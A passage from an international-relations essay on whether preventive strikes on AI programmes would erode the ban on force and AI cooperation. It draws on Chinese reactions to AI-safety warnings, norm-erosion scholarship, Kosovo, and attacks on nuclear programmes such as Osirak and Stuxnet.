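There is no real case to study, so the closest evidence of how other states would respond to a threat claim is China's reaction to two American publications in 2026, the CNAS report on artificial general intelligence and an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In the essay, published on 12 September, Amodei called on AI developers to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Neither publication is a threat claim in the strict sense, because neither came from a state.

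The official response to Amodei came from two ministries. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called on all parties to develop AI jointly for everyone's benefit. He blames "fear-mongering" in the English translation in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), but warns against "spreading threat narratives" in the Global Times version. The first wording suggests more strongly that the alarm is insincere. In both versions Guo says that such talk disrupts global AI governance, which is close to the worry behind premise 3, but he does not deny that advanced AI could be dangerous.

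The commerce ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry treated a company executive's personal essay as White House policy. This was plainly wrong about the slowdown, since Trump played down the idea the next day and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The ministry had more of a case on chips, because the essay supported restrictions that the American government already imposed.

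State media were blunter. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, and its editorials often go further than the government does. One editorial said the real aim of Amodei's essay was "to curb China's AI development", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' commentary on the CNAS report called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper also warned that such ideas could become policy, stressing that the report's author had worked in the White House and that Kurt Campbell, a former White House official, had helped to found CNAS. It added that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat. That is a reasonable objection to letting each state judge threats for itself,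 and it doesn't depend on CNAS's motives.

Disbelief can persist whatever the evidence. Another article in the newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who oppose a moratorium share the aim of containing China. An observer who sees the same motive behind opposite policies is like the observer in the table who learns nothing when A acts.

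The suspicion predates disputes over AI. In June 1999, after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo, China told the Security Council that humanitarian intervention promoted "hegemonism under the pretext of human rights" (quoted in Goodman). The complaint of 2026 had nearly the same form, with safety in place of human rights. More recent experience has probably reinforced the suspicion. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, links Beijing's fear that safety talks will be used for containment to Washington's earlier use of "national security" to justify blacklisting.

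China's leaders still appear to see AI as a risk. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's political security. He also said that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale, which put China's critical infrastructure at risk. This was close to a Chinese threat claim about American AI, though The Korea Times reports no call for action against American programmes. In the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy researcher Kendra Schaefer argues that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

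Part of the disagreement may also be an honest difference over timing. Kyle Chan argues in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies expect AI to take off much later than American companies do, partly because they have less computing power, and that Chinese policymakers seem to share this outlook. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes confidence in Beijing that the state could shut down a rogue AI and arrest those responsible. People who think this way resemble the sceptical observer in the table, who starts at 10%. Even an accuser with an excellent record would struggle to convince them, and would need to offer evidence about the technology as well as its own motives.

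Scholars and engineers have expressed similar doubts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and a research centre at Fudan University describes Anthropic's safety message as long-term positioning. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. Liu still takes the technology seriously, since he expects AI to match his own programming within about a year.

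Doubting an American company's motives does not rule out working with Americans. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a volume from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), opens with Xiao's essay "AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters". The next essay, by Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao, discusses how the two countries can expand cooperation on AI. The centre judges that both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue, but that mistrust has also grown (Tsinghua CISS).

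Public statements like Guo's are good evidence of how Beijing wants others to see American warnings, but weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. A government that took a warning seriously would still have reason to dismiss it in public if accepting it meant losing access to chips. State media are weaker evidence still, since their editors write for domestic readers as well as foreign ones. China is also the accused party, whereas Premise 3 depends more on governments with no programme at stake, such as those of India or Brazil. The polls about Iraq are more informative about those governments than anything in Global Times.

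The Chinese statements contain one hint about which threat claims China might believe. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that at the end of August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set conditions for AI talks with the United States. It demanded a clear distinction between "genuine security threats" and other claims, and proof that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. These demands may be a bargaining position, but a sincere sceptic would also make them, and meeting some of them would harm the United States much less than a strike that nobody believed was necessary. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raises the harder question of what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

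### Whether having to give a reason restrains states

Ryan Goodman, a law professor, disputes the assumption made so far, that a new justification for force gives states a new excuse, in the case of humanitarian intervention. He argues that legalising such intervention without the Security Council's approval could in important respects discourage wars with ulterior motives. More than 133 states had rejected a legal right to intervene in this way, and the most common objection was that aggressors would use it as a pretext.

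Goodman argues that the reason a leader gives for a war affects what the government can do next. To win support, leaders have to persuade officials, allies and voters, some of whom come to believe the stated reason and later hold the leaders to it. Goodman combines this argument with statistical studies of military disputes since 1816. Between two major powers, disputes over territory escalated to war with a probability of about 42%, compared with 18% for disputes over foreign policy and 6% for disputes over another state's government, the category closest to humanitarian intervention. A leader who has to present a seizure of territory as a humanitarian intervention may therefore end up in a kind of dispute that is easier to settle. Kosovo is a possible example, since NATO accepted terms in 1999 that gave it less than it had demanded before the bombing.

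Goodman calls these inferences speculative because the studies were not designed to test pretexts. Disputes over government may also be less likely to lead to war for reasons unrelated to how leaders describe them. If so, relabelling a territorial dispute would not make it safer.

Other scholars give reasons to doubt that having to justify force restrains states. O'Connell (2025) argues that the United States and its allies have promoted an order in which they claim a right to use force with "only the thinnest veneer of legal support". If that little support is enough, having to give a reason restrains them very little. O'Mahoney, a political scientist at the University of Reading, finds that the justifications states can convincingly give for violence have changed as war has lost legitimacy, which supports Goodman's premise that justifications matter. But O'Mahoney also finds that wars increasingly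 take the form of a fait accompli, which suggests that some governments adapt by acting before anyone can argue with them.

A strike on an AI programme would suit that approach well because it could be over in a night. Rescuing a population usually takes months, which gives journalists and allies time to compare the intervening army's actions with its government's promises. Sabotage that the attacker never admits would escape the constraint altogether.

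The type of dispute also matters. A quarrel over a rival's AI programme is more like a foreign policy dispute than a humanitarian one, and in the studies Goodman uses, foreign policy disputes between major powers escalated about three times as often as disputes over a state's government. Public persuasion could also have the opposite effect to the one he hopes for. Voters who believe that a foreign army is protecting refugees may accept a ceasefire once the refugees are safe, but those who believe that a rival's AI could kill everyone may refuse any settlement that leaves the rival's researchers at work, even if their leaders exaggerated the danger and now want to compromise.

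Goodman's argument also needs a justification that other states accept, and none exists for attacks on AI programmes. If states agreed that a state could act only when a rival had crossed a defined limit and refused inspection, a state that wanted to cripple a competitor would have to demand inspections first. If the competitor agreed and the inspectors found nothing, the accuser would have to back down or reveal that its reason was a pretext.

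Iraq came close to this test. Inspectors were in the country and had asked for more time when the United States and its allies invaded. Goodman replies that one case cannot discredit a general tendency, and that the United States did not present the war as a humanitarian one. The second reply helps him less on AI, because a claim that a training run is a threat is much more like the claim about Iraq's weapons than like the case for a rescue. Still, the inspections made the weapons claim easier to doubt before the war began, and several governments cited them when they refused to support the war. The accusers lost credibility as a result, although the prospect of losing it had not deterred them.

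## How a breach weakens or strengthens a norm

A breach weakens a norm only if it changes what others do or what they think they owe each other. Thieves break the law against theft every day, and hardly anyone concludes that theft has become acceptable. When other governments disbelieve a state's threat claim, that state loses credibility. According to Premise 4, the norm it broke also weakens, but this doesn't follow automatically.

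### How norms lose their hold

Political scientists studied how norms arise and spread long before they studied how norms fall apart. Ryder McKeown took up the second question in a 2009 article on the ban on torture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials authorised interrogation methods such as waterboarding. McKeown argued that they both broke the ban and campaigned to loosen it, by presenting a humanitarian question as one of national security. He concluded that the norm faced a crisis of legitimacy inside the United States, and that further torture by liberal states might spread the crisis abroad. He also thought that a public challenge always weakens a norm to some degree, even if its defenders win most of the argument.

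In *death to norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), the political scientist Charli Carpenter was not convinced by McKeown's argument. McKeown relied heavily on the apathy of the American public, but she thought other governments' reactions were a better test. A violation might also damage the violator's moral authority and leave the norm intact. Carpenter did agree that claiming a right to do something differs from doing it and denying it. She wondered whether activists who pressed the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terrorist suspects were defeating their own purpose. By the same reasoning, a covert attack on a data centre might harm the ban on force less than an open attack with a published justification.

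Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn (2012) argue that a norm begins to erode when a state breaks it and goes unpunished, which leads others to follow. The norm is gone once people no longer call the behaviour a violation. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they use six cases to explain why some challenged norms die while others survive in a narrower form. Either outcome requires the challengers to be stronger than the defenders. When they are, a precise norm tends to die if the world around it is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings usually survives with a smaller scope.

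The law of self-defence seems to fit the pattern for vague norms, since governments have stretched the meaning of "imminent" while keeping the rule. The AI norms are also vague, but the conditions around them are changing quickly, so neither pattern clearly applies.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, argue that a dispute's effect on a norm depends on what the dispute is about. In applicatory contestation, states accept the norm but argue over whether or how it applies to a case. In validity contestation, they argue over whether the norm should bind anyone at all. Arguments over application are normal, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and these arguments often make the rule more precise. Arguments over validity challenge the shared reason for obeying the norm. If enough states come to doubt that reason, they stop criticising violations,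 and violations spread.

The responsibility to protect is their example of a norm that survived constant argument. UN members agreed in 2005 that every government must protect its people from mass atrocities, and that if a government fails, other states should act through the Security Council. In 2008 a cyclone struck Myanmar, whose military rulers refused foreign help. France's foreign minister proposed invoking the new principle, but other governments declined. The dispute made it clearer that the principle does not cover natural disasters unless the government itself is responsible for massive harm to its people, and hardly anybody questioned the principle itself.

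The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, after campaigners had encouraged non-whaling countries to join and vote for it. The United States threatened sanctions against states that held out, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. But the argument later moved from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified at all. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Japan in 2019. A limit on AI that states accepted only under threat of sabotage could be fragile for the same reason.

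*International Norm Disputes* (2023) compares six norms and again finds that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims. Its two historical cases are privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. The loss of an old norm can be a great improvement, as it was with the slave trade, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the same with AI.

The distinction between application and validity is harder to draw in a diplomatic dispute than in theory. Governments seldom announce that a norm no longer binds them, and a state can make a norm meaningless by claiming one exception after another. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann partly account for this, since they expect erosion when contestation becomes constant. The responsibility to protect has also fared worse than their 2013 paper suggested. Governments still affirm it, but for more than a decade after the interventions of 2011 the Security Council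 authorised no further use of force against a government to protect its people.

A state that attacked an AI programme could argue about how the ban on force applies, for example by claiming that the right of self-defence permits attacking a training run whose product the rival has ordered its army to use. Or it could challenge the ban's validity by claiming that the ban makes no sense in an age of superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja do some of both when they call sabotage self-defence and predict that norms will adapt.

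### Signs that a norm has weakened

*Norms under Challenge* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2019) introduces a set of studies that measure a norm's strength by four indicators. These indicators would apply to a strike on an AI programme roughly as follows.

| Indicator | What to look at | Sign of erosion after a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Whether states follow the norm | More states attack or sabotage AI programmes |
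| Third-party reactions | Whether uninvolved states criticise the breach | They stay silent, or call the strike justified |
| Acceptance in words ("concordance") | Whether states endorse the norm in speeches, votes and treaties | They stop affirming the ban on force, or the promise to discuss AI together |
| Implementation | Whether states build the norm into laws and procedures | They write preventive strikes into military doctrine, or stop sending experts to AI bodies |

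These indicators can give different results. The ban on torture looks weak if measured by compliance, because many governments torture people, but strong if measured by what governments say, because almost none of them defends torture. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review of the field, notes that researchers with different ideas of a norm's strength have often reached competing conclusions.

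Governments would react to a strike within days, but changes in military doctrine could take years to appear. Anyone who declared in the week after an attack that a norm had collapsed would be relying almost entirely on third-party reactions, which governments might still be adjusting to find out what their allies thought.

### Precedent and imitation

A breach becomes a precedent when other governments start to treat the act as permitted. Silence may be enough, because a government that disagreed with the attacker's justification would have good reason to object before others relied on it. But some governments would stay silent even if they disagreed, because they feared the attacker or needed its trade.

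A preventive attack may set a wider precedent than the attacker intended. Suppose a state bombs a data centre because it has excellent secret evidence that the owner is about to lose control of an AI. The attacker would like others to conclude that a state may act on evidence this strong, but governments that never see the evidence learn only that a state may bomb a data centre when it claims there is a danger.

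A state can also copy another's justification without accepting that the first act was lawful. In 1965 the United States sent troops to the Dominican Republic, and President Lyndon Johnson said the American nations could not permit another communist government in the Western Hemisphere. Three years later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, saying that a threat to socialism in one country concerned all socialist countries. The lawyers Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband argued that the Soviet doctrine echoed the American one, with each superpower claiming the right to police its own bloc.

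It is hard to show that the American words caused the Soviet invasion, since Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, long before Johnson's speech. More plausibly, echoing those words made the invasion easier for Moscow to defend and harder for Washington to condemn. Copying a justification matters more when it changes a decision, for example if officials who want a strike can overcome doubtful colleagues by pointing out that a rival has already claimed the right. A justification based on the danger of AI would be easy to copy, because the copying state would not need to show that anyone had planned an attack.

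### Hypocrisy

A state that breaks a norm it has preached to others becomes less able to defend it. Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that a state with no military equal often fails to get its way partly because power works best when it is legitimate, and only others can grant that legitimacy. The dominant state therefore promotes general principles and builds institutions around them, but its interests sometimes conflict with both. Finnemore thinks some hypocrisy is useful, because a government that keeps professing an ideal it cannot always follow may be held to it later. Unrestrained hypocrisy, however, undermines the legitimacy of the state's power.

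Hypocrisy also does more harm once somebody proves it. Farrell and Finnemore (2013) argued in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* that the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden were dangerous less for their new information than for documenting what the American government was doing and why. This complicates Carpenter's suggestion that a denied breach does less harm than an avowed one. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI programme while calling for cooperation on AI safety would lose the advantage of denial once someone published files documenting the sabotage.

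In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) tested one way hypocrisy might hurt a country's efforts to criticise and penalise others. Whataboutism means answering criticism by accusing the critic of a similar fault. In two survey experiments covering various international issues, such replies lowered Americans' approval of the US position and their support for punishing other countries. Accusations about similar and recent misdeeds had the most influence, while the identity of the accusing state made no significant difference. US counter-messages often failed to reverse these effects.

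If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre and China bombed a Taiwanese one two years later, the American precedent would be similar and recent. On these results, a Chinese reply that cited it should reduce American support for sanctions, and Washington might not be able to persuade the public to back them. However, the experiments measure opinion in a single country, and voters who no longer want to punish an act may still think it wrong. The results are therefore evidence of weakening in one of the four indicators, third-party reactions, and only if governments follow their voters.

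At Nuremberg, Admiral Karl Dönitz was accused of breaking the rules of submarine warfare, and his lawyer produced evidence that the US Navy had fought in a similar way in the Pacific. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules, but did not punish him for it. The Allies' conduct therefore kept the norm from being enforced in this case, although the judgment confirmed that the norm existed.

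### Withdrawal from institutions

A breach can also damage a norm by driving states out of the bodies that maintain it. The state that committed the breach may leave to avoid being judged. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, after losing an argument over jurisdiction, and in October announced that it would no longer accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. A victim might leave because it no longer wants to share information with the state that attacked it.

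A state can leave a treaty body without rejecting its norm. Canada left the International Whaling Commission in 1982 but, as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann note, neither hunted whales commercially nor promoted whaling abroad. When Japan left in 2019, it resumed commercial hunting in its own waters but gave up its hunt in the Antarctic.

Withdrawal would matter more for AI than for whaling, because the strongest existing norms on AI are procedural, such as consulting other governments in international forums. A state that left every AI forum could no longer follow that norm, whereas a state that leaves the whaling commission can still refrain from whaling.

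### Why norms often survive

In 1970 Franck published an article asking who had killed Article 2(4), the UN Charter's ban on force. He pointed to the many outbreaks of fighting since 1945 and blamed the rule's failure on changes that the Charter's drafters had not provided for. States increasingly fought through rebels and proxies, nuclear weapons made it look reckless to wait to be attacked, and the superpowers claimed special rights in their own regions. In his view, the gap between the rule and what governments thought their interests required had become too wide.

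Louis Henkin replied the following year that reports of the article's death were greatly exaggerated. He argued that counting wars shows where a ban has failed but leaves out the wars that governments decided not to fight. He added that even governments that went to war often limited their aims or weapons because they knew that others considered force unlawful. His point about wars that never happened is good but hard to test, because nuclear weapons and trade may also have prevented them.

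After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Franck wrote that Article 2(4) had died again, this time perhaps for good. This second verdict is some evidence for Henkin, because it implies that the rule was alive at some point after Franck first declared it dead.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, make a similar case for norms in general. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had declared dead or dying: the bans on torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the duty to declare war. They find that states modified or replaced these norms, or stopped needing them, but did not simply abandon them. Norms can survive much non-compliance because each belongs to a larger structure of related norms. Percy and Sandholtz recommend studying norms over long periods, because one that seems to be declining sometimes returns in a modified form.

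The International Court of Justice made a legal version of this argument in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had defended its actions as helping El Salvador resist Nicaraguan aggression. The Court rejected that defence, but held that when a state justifies its conduct by appealing to an exception within a rule, the appeal tends "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the justification is valid. By pleading self-defence, the United States had accepted that it needed a justification.

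A state that falsely claimed self-defence after bombing a data centre could confirm the ban on force in the same way. But the Court added that a state's reliance on a novel right or an unprecedented exception might help to change the law if other states shared the view in principle. The claim that a training run counts as an armed attack would be novel in this sense. The Court's reasoning also concerns whether a rule still exists in law, so a rule that states always broke with insincere excuses would remain law even though it protected nobody.

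Condemning a breach can strengthen a norm. After Iraq invaded and annexed Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council declared the annexation void and later authorised the war that reversed it, which probably made conquest look less attractive to other states. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, traces how findings that Israel and the United States had deviated from the torture ban led to a General Comment, an official interpretation of the torture convention, that reaffirmed the ban. Both responses depended on an institution with the authority to call the act a breach. The UN's AI bodies have no such authority, so it would fall to the Security Council and the General Assembly to call an attack on an AI programme a breach.

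### Kosovo

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 gives some support both to the view that a breach weakens a norm and to the view that it can strengthen one. NATO wanted to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo, and it acted without the Security Council's approval because Russia and China would have vetoed it. Most NATO members avoided claiming a general right to intervene. Klaus Kinkel, then Germany's foreign minister, had told his parliament in October 1998 that NATO's decision must not become a precedent.

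Two days after the bombing began, Russia asked the Council to demand that it stop. The Council rejected the draft by 12 votes to 3, although NATO members cast five of the 12. By Goodman's count, most governments still rejected a legal right of humanitarian intervention. They seem to have been more willing to excuse NATO than to change the rule for it.

The war did more immediate harm to cooperation on other subjects. Russia suspended most of its cooperation with NATO. Its parliament postponed an imminent vote on START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and did not approve the treaty until April 2000. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had used outdated maps. China did not believe this explanation and suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and human rights.

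These reactions are probably the best evidence in the Kosovo case for premise 4 as it applies to AI, because a disputed use of force interrupted unrelated work on dangerous technology. But the interruptions were mostly temporary and did not affect everything. China and the United States agreed terms for China's entry into the World Trade Organization that November. Russia's parliament had already delayed START II before Kosovo and disliked the treaty for other reasons.

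NATO's intervention in Kosovo helped to produce a new norm, the responsibility to protect, which an international commission set up by Canada proposed in 2001. The commission wanted the permanent members of the Security Council not to veto humanitarian interventions, and suggested that the General Assembly could act if the Council was blocked. The version that governments adopted in 2005 omitted both ideas and left any decision to use force with the Council. NATO's breach therefore led governments to take its humanitarian reason more seriously, but they did not accept its claim to act without the Council's approval.

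Russia later echoed the Western arguments. When it invaded Georgia in August 2008, its officials spoke of genocide and of a responsibility to protect people in the breakaway region of South Ossetia. In 2014 Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo's separation from Serbia as a precedent for Crimea's from Ukraine. Most governments rejected both comparisons. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann report that other states treated the Georgian case as a misuse of the responsibility to protect, so the dispute was about how the norm applied.

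Russia had strategic reasons for both interventions and would probably have justified them differently if NATO had never bombed Belgrade. Even so, borrowing NATO's language gave sympathetic governments an argument to repeat. Kosovo was therefore a partial success for the norm on force, whose central procedure survived, but a more serious setback for arms control. A one-year gap did little harm to START II, because both countries already had far more warheads than the treaty allowed and no new danger was imminent. A year without talks on AI could do much more harm if the technology advanced as quickly as MAIM's supporters fear.

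### When nobody enforces a norm

A defender of preventive action can object that doing nothing may also weaken a norm. When Italy invaded Abyssinia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions that left out oil, and lifted them the next year after Italy had won. The League's promise to protect its members had little credibility afterwards. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, raised the same problem over Kosovo. He asked the war's opponents whether a coalition ready to stop the genocide in Rwanda should have stood aside because the Security Council had not approved, and asked the war's supporters whether such wars might set dangerous precedents.

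Syria shows how enforcing one norm can mean breaking another. In 2012 President Barack Obama warned that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. After the sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, he threatened to strike but did not, and Syria agreed to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and give up the stockpile it declared. Further chemical attacks followed, and the United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. Most lawyers considered the strikes illegal.

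In April 2018 only Russia, China and Bolivia voted for a Council draft condemning the second round of strikes. Reports of chemical attacks became rare afterwards, though by then the government had recovered much of the country and had less use for them. It remains unclear whether the strikes strengthened the ban on chemical weapons more than they weakened the ban on force. The 2013 episode is more encouraging for MAIM, because an illegal threat appears to have helped bring a state into a treaty with inspections, though the later attacks showed how incomplete those inspections were.

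In both Abyssinia and Syria, states had agreed on a prohibition before anyone had to decide whether to enforce it. No such prohibition covers dangerous AI programmes, so inaction could not damage the credibility of an existing rule. It could still weaken a norm that is only beginning to form. If a company broke its own safety promises and suffered no consequence, its competitors would have less reason to keep theirs. But governments could respond with public criticism, sanctions or a refusal to trade, so the case for force has to rest on what bombing would achieve beyond these measures.

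This would change if states signed a treaty limiting AI development. A party that secretly exceeded the limit and went unpunished would give the others a strong reason to leave. Enforcement would then protect a norm that existed, and a state that declined to act would have to count the damage to the treaty as a cost of its restraint. (That damage is separate from whatever the programme itself might do.)

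### When each effect should be stronger

Researchers broadly agree on which factors to examine but disagree about how much power matters. Sandholtz (2019), in *Norm Contestation, Robustness, and Replacement*, attributes the outcome of a challenge to the characteristics of the norm's challengers and defenders, the nature of the dispute, and how deeply institutions have built the norm into their work. Panke and Petersohn expect change when the challengers are stronger, but Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that the norms in their studies stayed surprisingly robust and that the challengers' relative power did not determine the result.

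These findings come mostly from established norms, because scholars rarely write about norms that failed before anyone named them. They therefore apply better to the ban on force than to the emerging norms on AI. The ban appears in the UN Charter, other treaties, court rulings and military manuals. A single strike would probably leave it largely intact if the attacker claimed self-defence and its own allies publicly rejected the claim. Criticism from allies would be especially informative, since rivals would condemn the strike anyway. The ban would weaken more if several powerful states announced that it could not apply to advanced AI, struck repeatedly, and other states did not object.

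After one attack, states might abandon the young norm of discussing AI together simply because the victim refused to meet the attacker, even if no state argued that the norm was wrong. This would be most likely if the attack came before the United States and China had agreed on anything they valued. It would be less likely if talks had already produced benefits that the victim did not want to lose, as trade had for China in 1999.

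Disbelief in a threat claim also has opposite effects on these two norms. Governments that think the claim is a pretext will tend to call the strike a violation, which helps to preserve the ban on force. But disbelief makes cooperation on AI harder, because a government that thinks a rival lied about a danger to cripple its programme will distrust that rival's next warning and inspectors. Premise 4 is therefore doubtful for the general ban on force and much more plausible for AI governance, where states have to believe each other's statements about the technology.

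## What attacks on nuclear programmes did to non-proliferation

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest historical test of whether preventive action damages cooperation. The attackers feared a weapon that did not yet exist, and the countries they attacked already belonged to a treaty that provided for inspections. The evidence is thin, though, because Israel and the United States carried out most of the relevant attacks, and the most important case, Iran, is still unfolding.

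The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear powers and commits them to pursue disarmament. The other parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but they promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each country tells the agency what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors verify this by measuring the material, sealing containers and installing cameras. A party may leave the treaty with three months' notice if extraordinary circumstances threaten its supreme interests, according to Business Today's *Iran moves to fast track exit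 from Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*.

An attack may delay the target's nuclear programme. It may also change how much the target cooperates with inspectors, and it may strengthen or weaken the whole non-proliferation regime, meaning the treaty, the inspectorate and other states' support for both. A government that calls its attack a success usually means only that it delayed the programme.

### Osirak, 1981

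On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had almost finished building. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections. Israel, which has never joined the treaty, claimed self-defence and said that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487. It called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and asked Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel ignored the request. In 1982 the IAEA's members rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out and suspended its participation for several months. The raid therefore disrupted the IAEA for a time, mainly because its members disagreed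 about how to punish Israel.

The norm against attacking nuclear sites became more explicit after Osirak. In 1985 and 1990, the IAEA's members adopted resolutions that call any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility a violation of the UN Charter. Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor during the 1980s had given them another reason to do so. An attacker can still argue that a facility was not peaceful.

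Scholars disagree about how much the raid on Osiraq delayed Iraq's nuclear programme. Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that it did not substantially delay the programme and may even have hastened it. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing any misuse.

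Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, found that the raid on Osirak pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment, but also triggered a covert weapons programme. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting without a firm political decision to build a bomb. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention and put him to work on a bomb. The programme was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

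Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer both reject the claim that the raid was a clean success, and differ mainly over whether it delayed Iraq's programme. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making his job easier. But that war and the inspections after it ended the programme. Whether Iraq would have got further without the raid depends on what Saddam would then have decided, which can't be determined from the sources.

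After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept admitting IAEA inspectors to its declared facilities while it built a weapons programme out of their sight. Anyone who judged the raid in the 1980s by counting inspections would have concluded that it had not harmed non-proliferation.

When inspectors discovered the deception after 1991, governments responded by strengthening the IAEA. Under the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement available since 1997, inspectors can get more information and visit more places, including some that a country has not declared. This made the regime stronger in the long run, but the raid deserves little credit, because the reform was a response to the secret programme that the raid had helped to create.

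### Syria, 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018. In April 2008 American officials published evidence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied that it was a reactor.

The Security Council did not condemn Israel's attack in Syria, most Arab governments kept quiet, and North Korea was one of the few states to object. Israel had not claimed a right to attack, so there was no such claim for other governments to reject. Syria also did not want attention. ElBaradei, still the head of the IAEA, objected because neither Israel nor the United States had given the agency its information before the bombing, when inspectors could have checked it.

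The delay appears to have been permanent, since there is no public sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor. Syria cleared the site, allowed IAEA inspectors one visit in June 2008 and refused the agency's requests to return. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's 35-member board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

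The Syrian case gives the most support to preventive action, because one raid ended the project with little visible harm to the treaty. But the conditions were unusually good. The project depended on a single building and a foreign supplier, the attacker kept silent, and Syria had a secret to protect. A large AI company has many buildings and a public product, and it would have every reason to complain about an attack.

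Less reassuringly, governments' silence may also mean that they had become more willing to accept such attacks, at least against a country few of them trusted. Their muted reaction to the attack on Syria doesn't show whether this was the reason or whether they simply found it convenient to stay quiet.

### Stuxnet and later sabotage

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally admitted responsibility. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. American officials privately claimed that Stuxnet delayed the programme by 18 months to two years, but outside analysts have often thought the delay was shorter.

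Stuxnet did little visible harm to inspections. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Natanz, and outsiders estimated the damage partly from the agency's counts of working centrifuges. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its enrichment and accept wider inspections, so Stuxnet evidently did not rule out an agreement. It is much harder to say whether it helped bring one about, because Iran was also under heavy economic sanctions.

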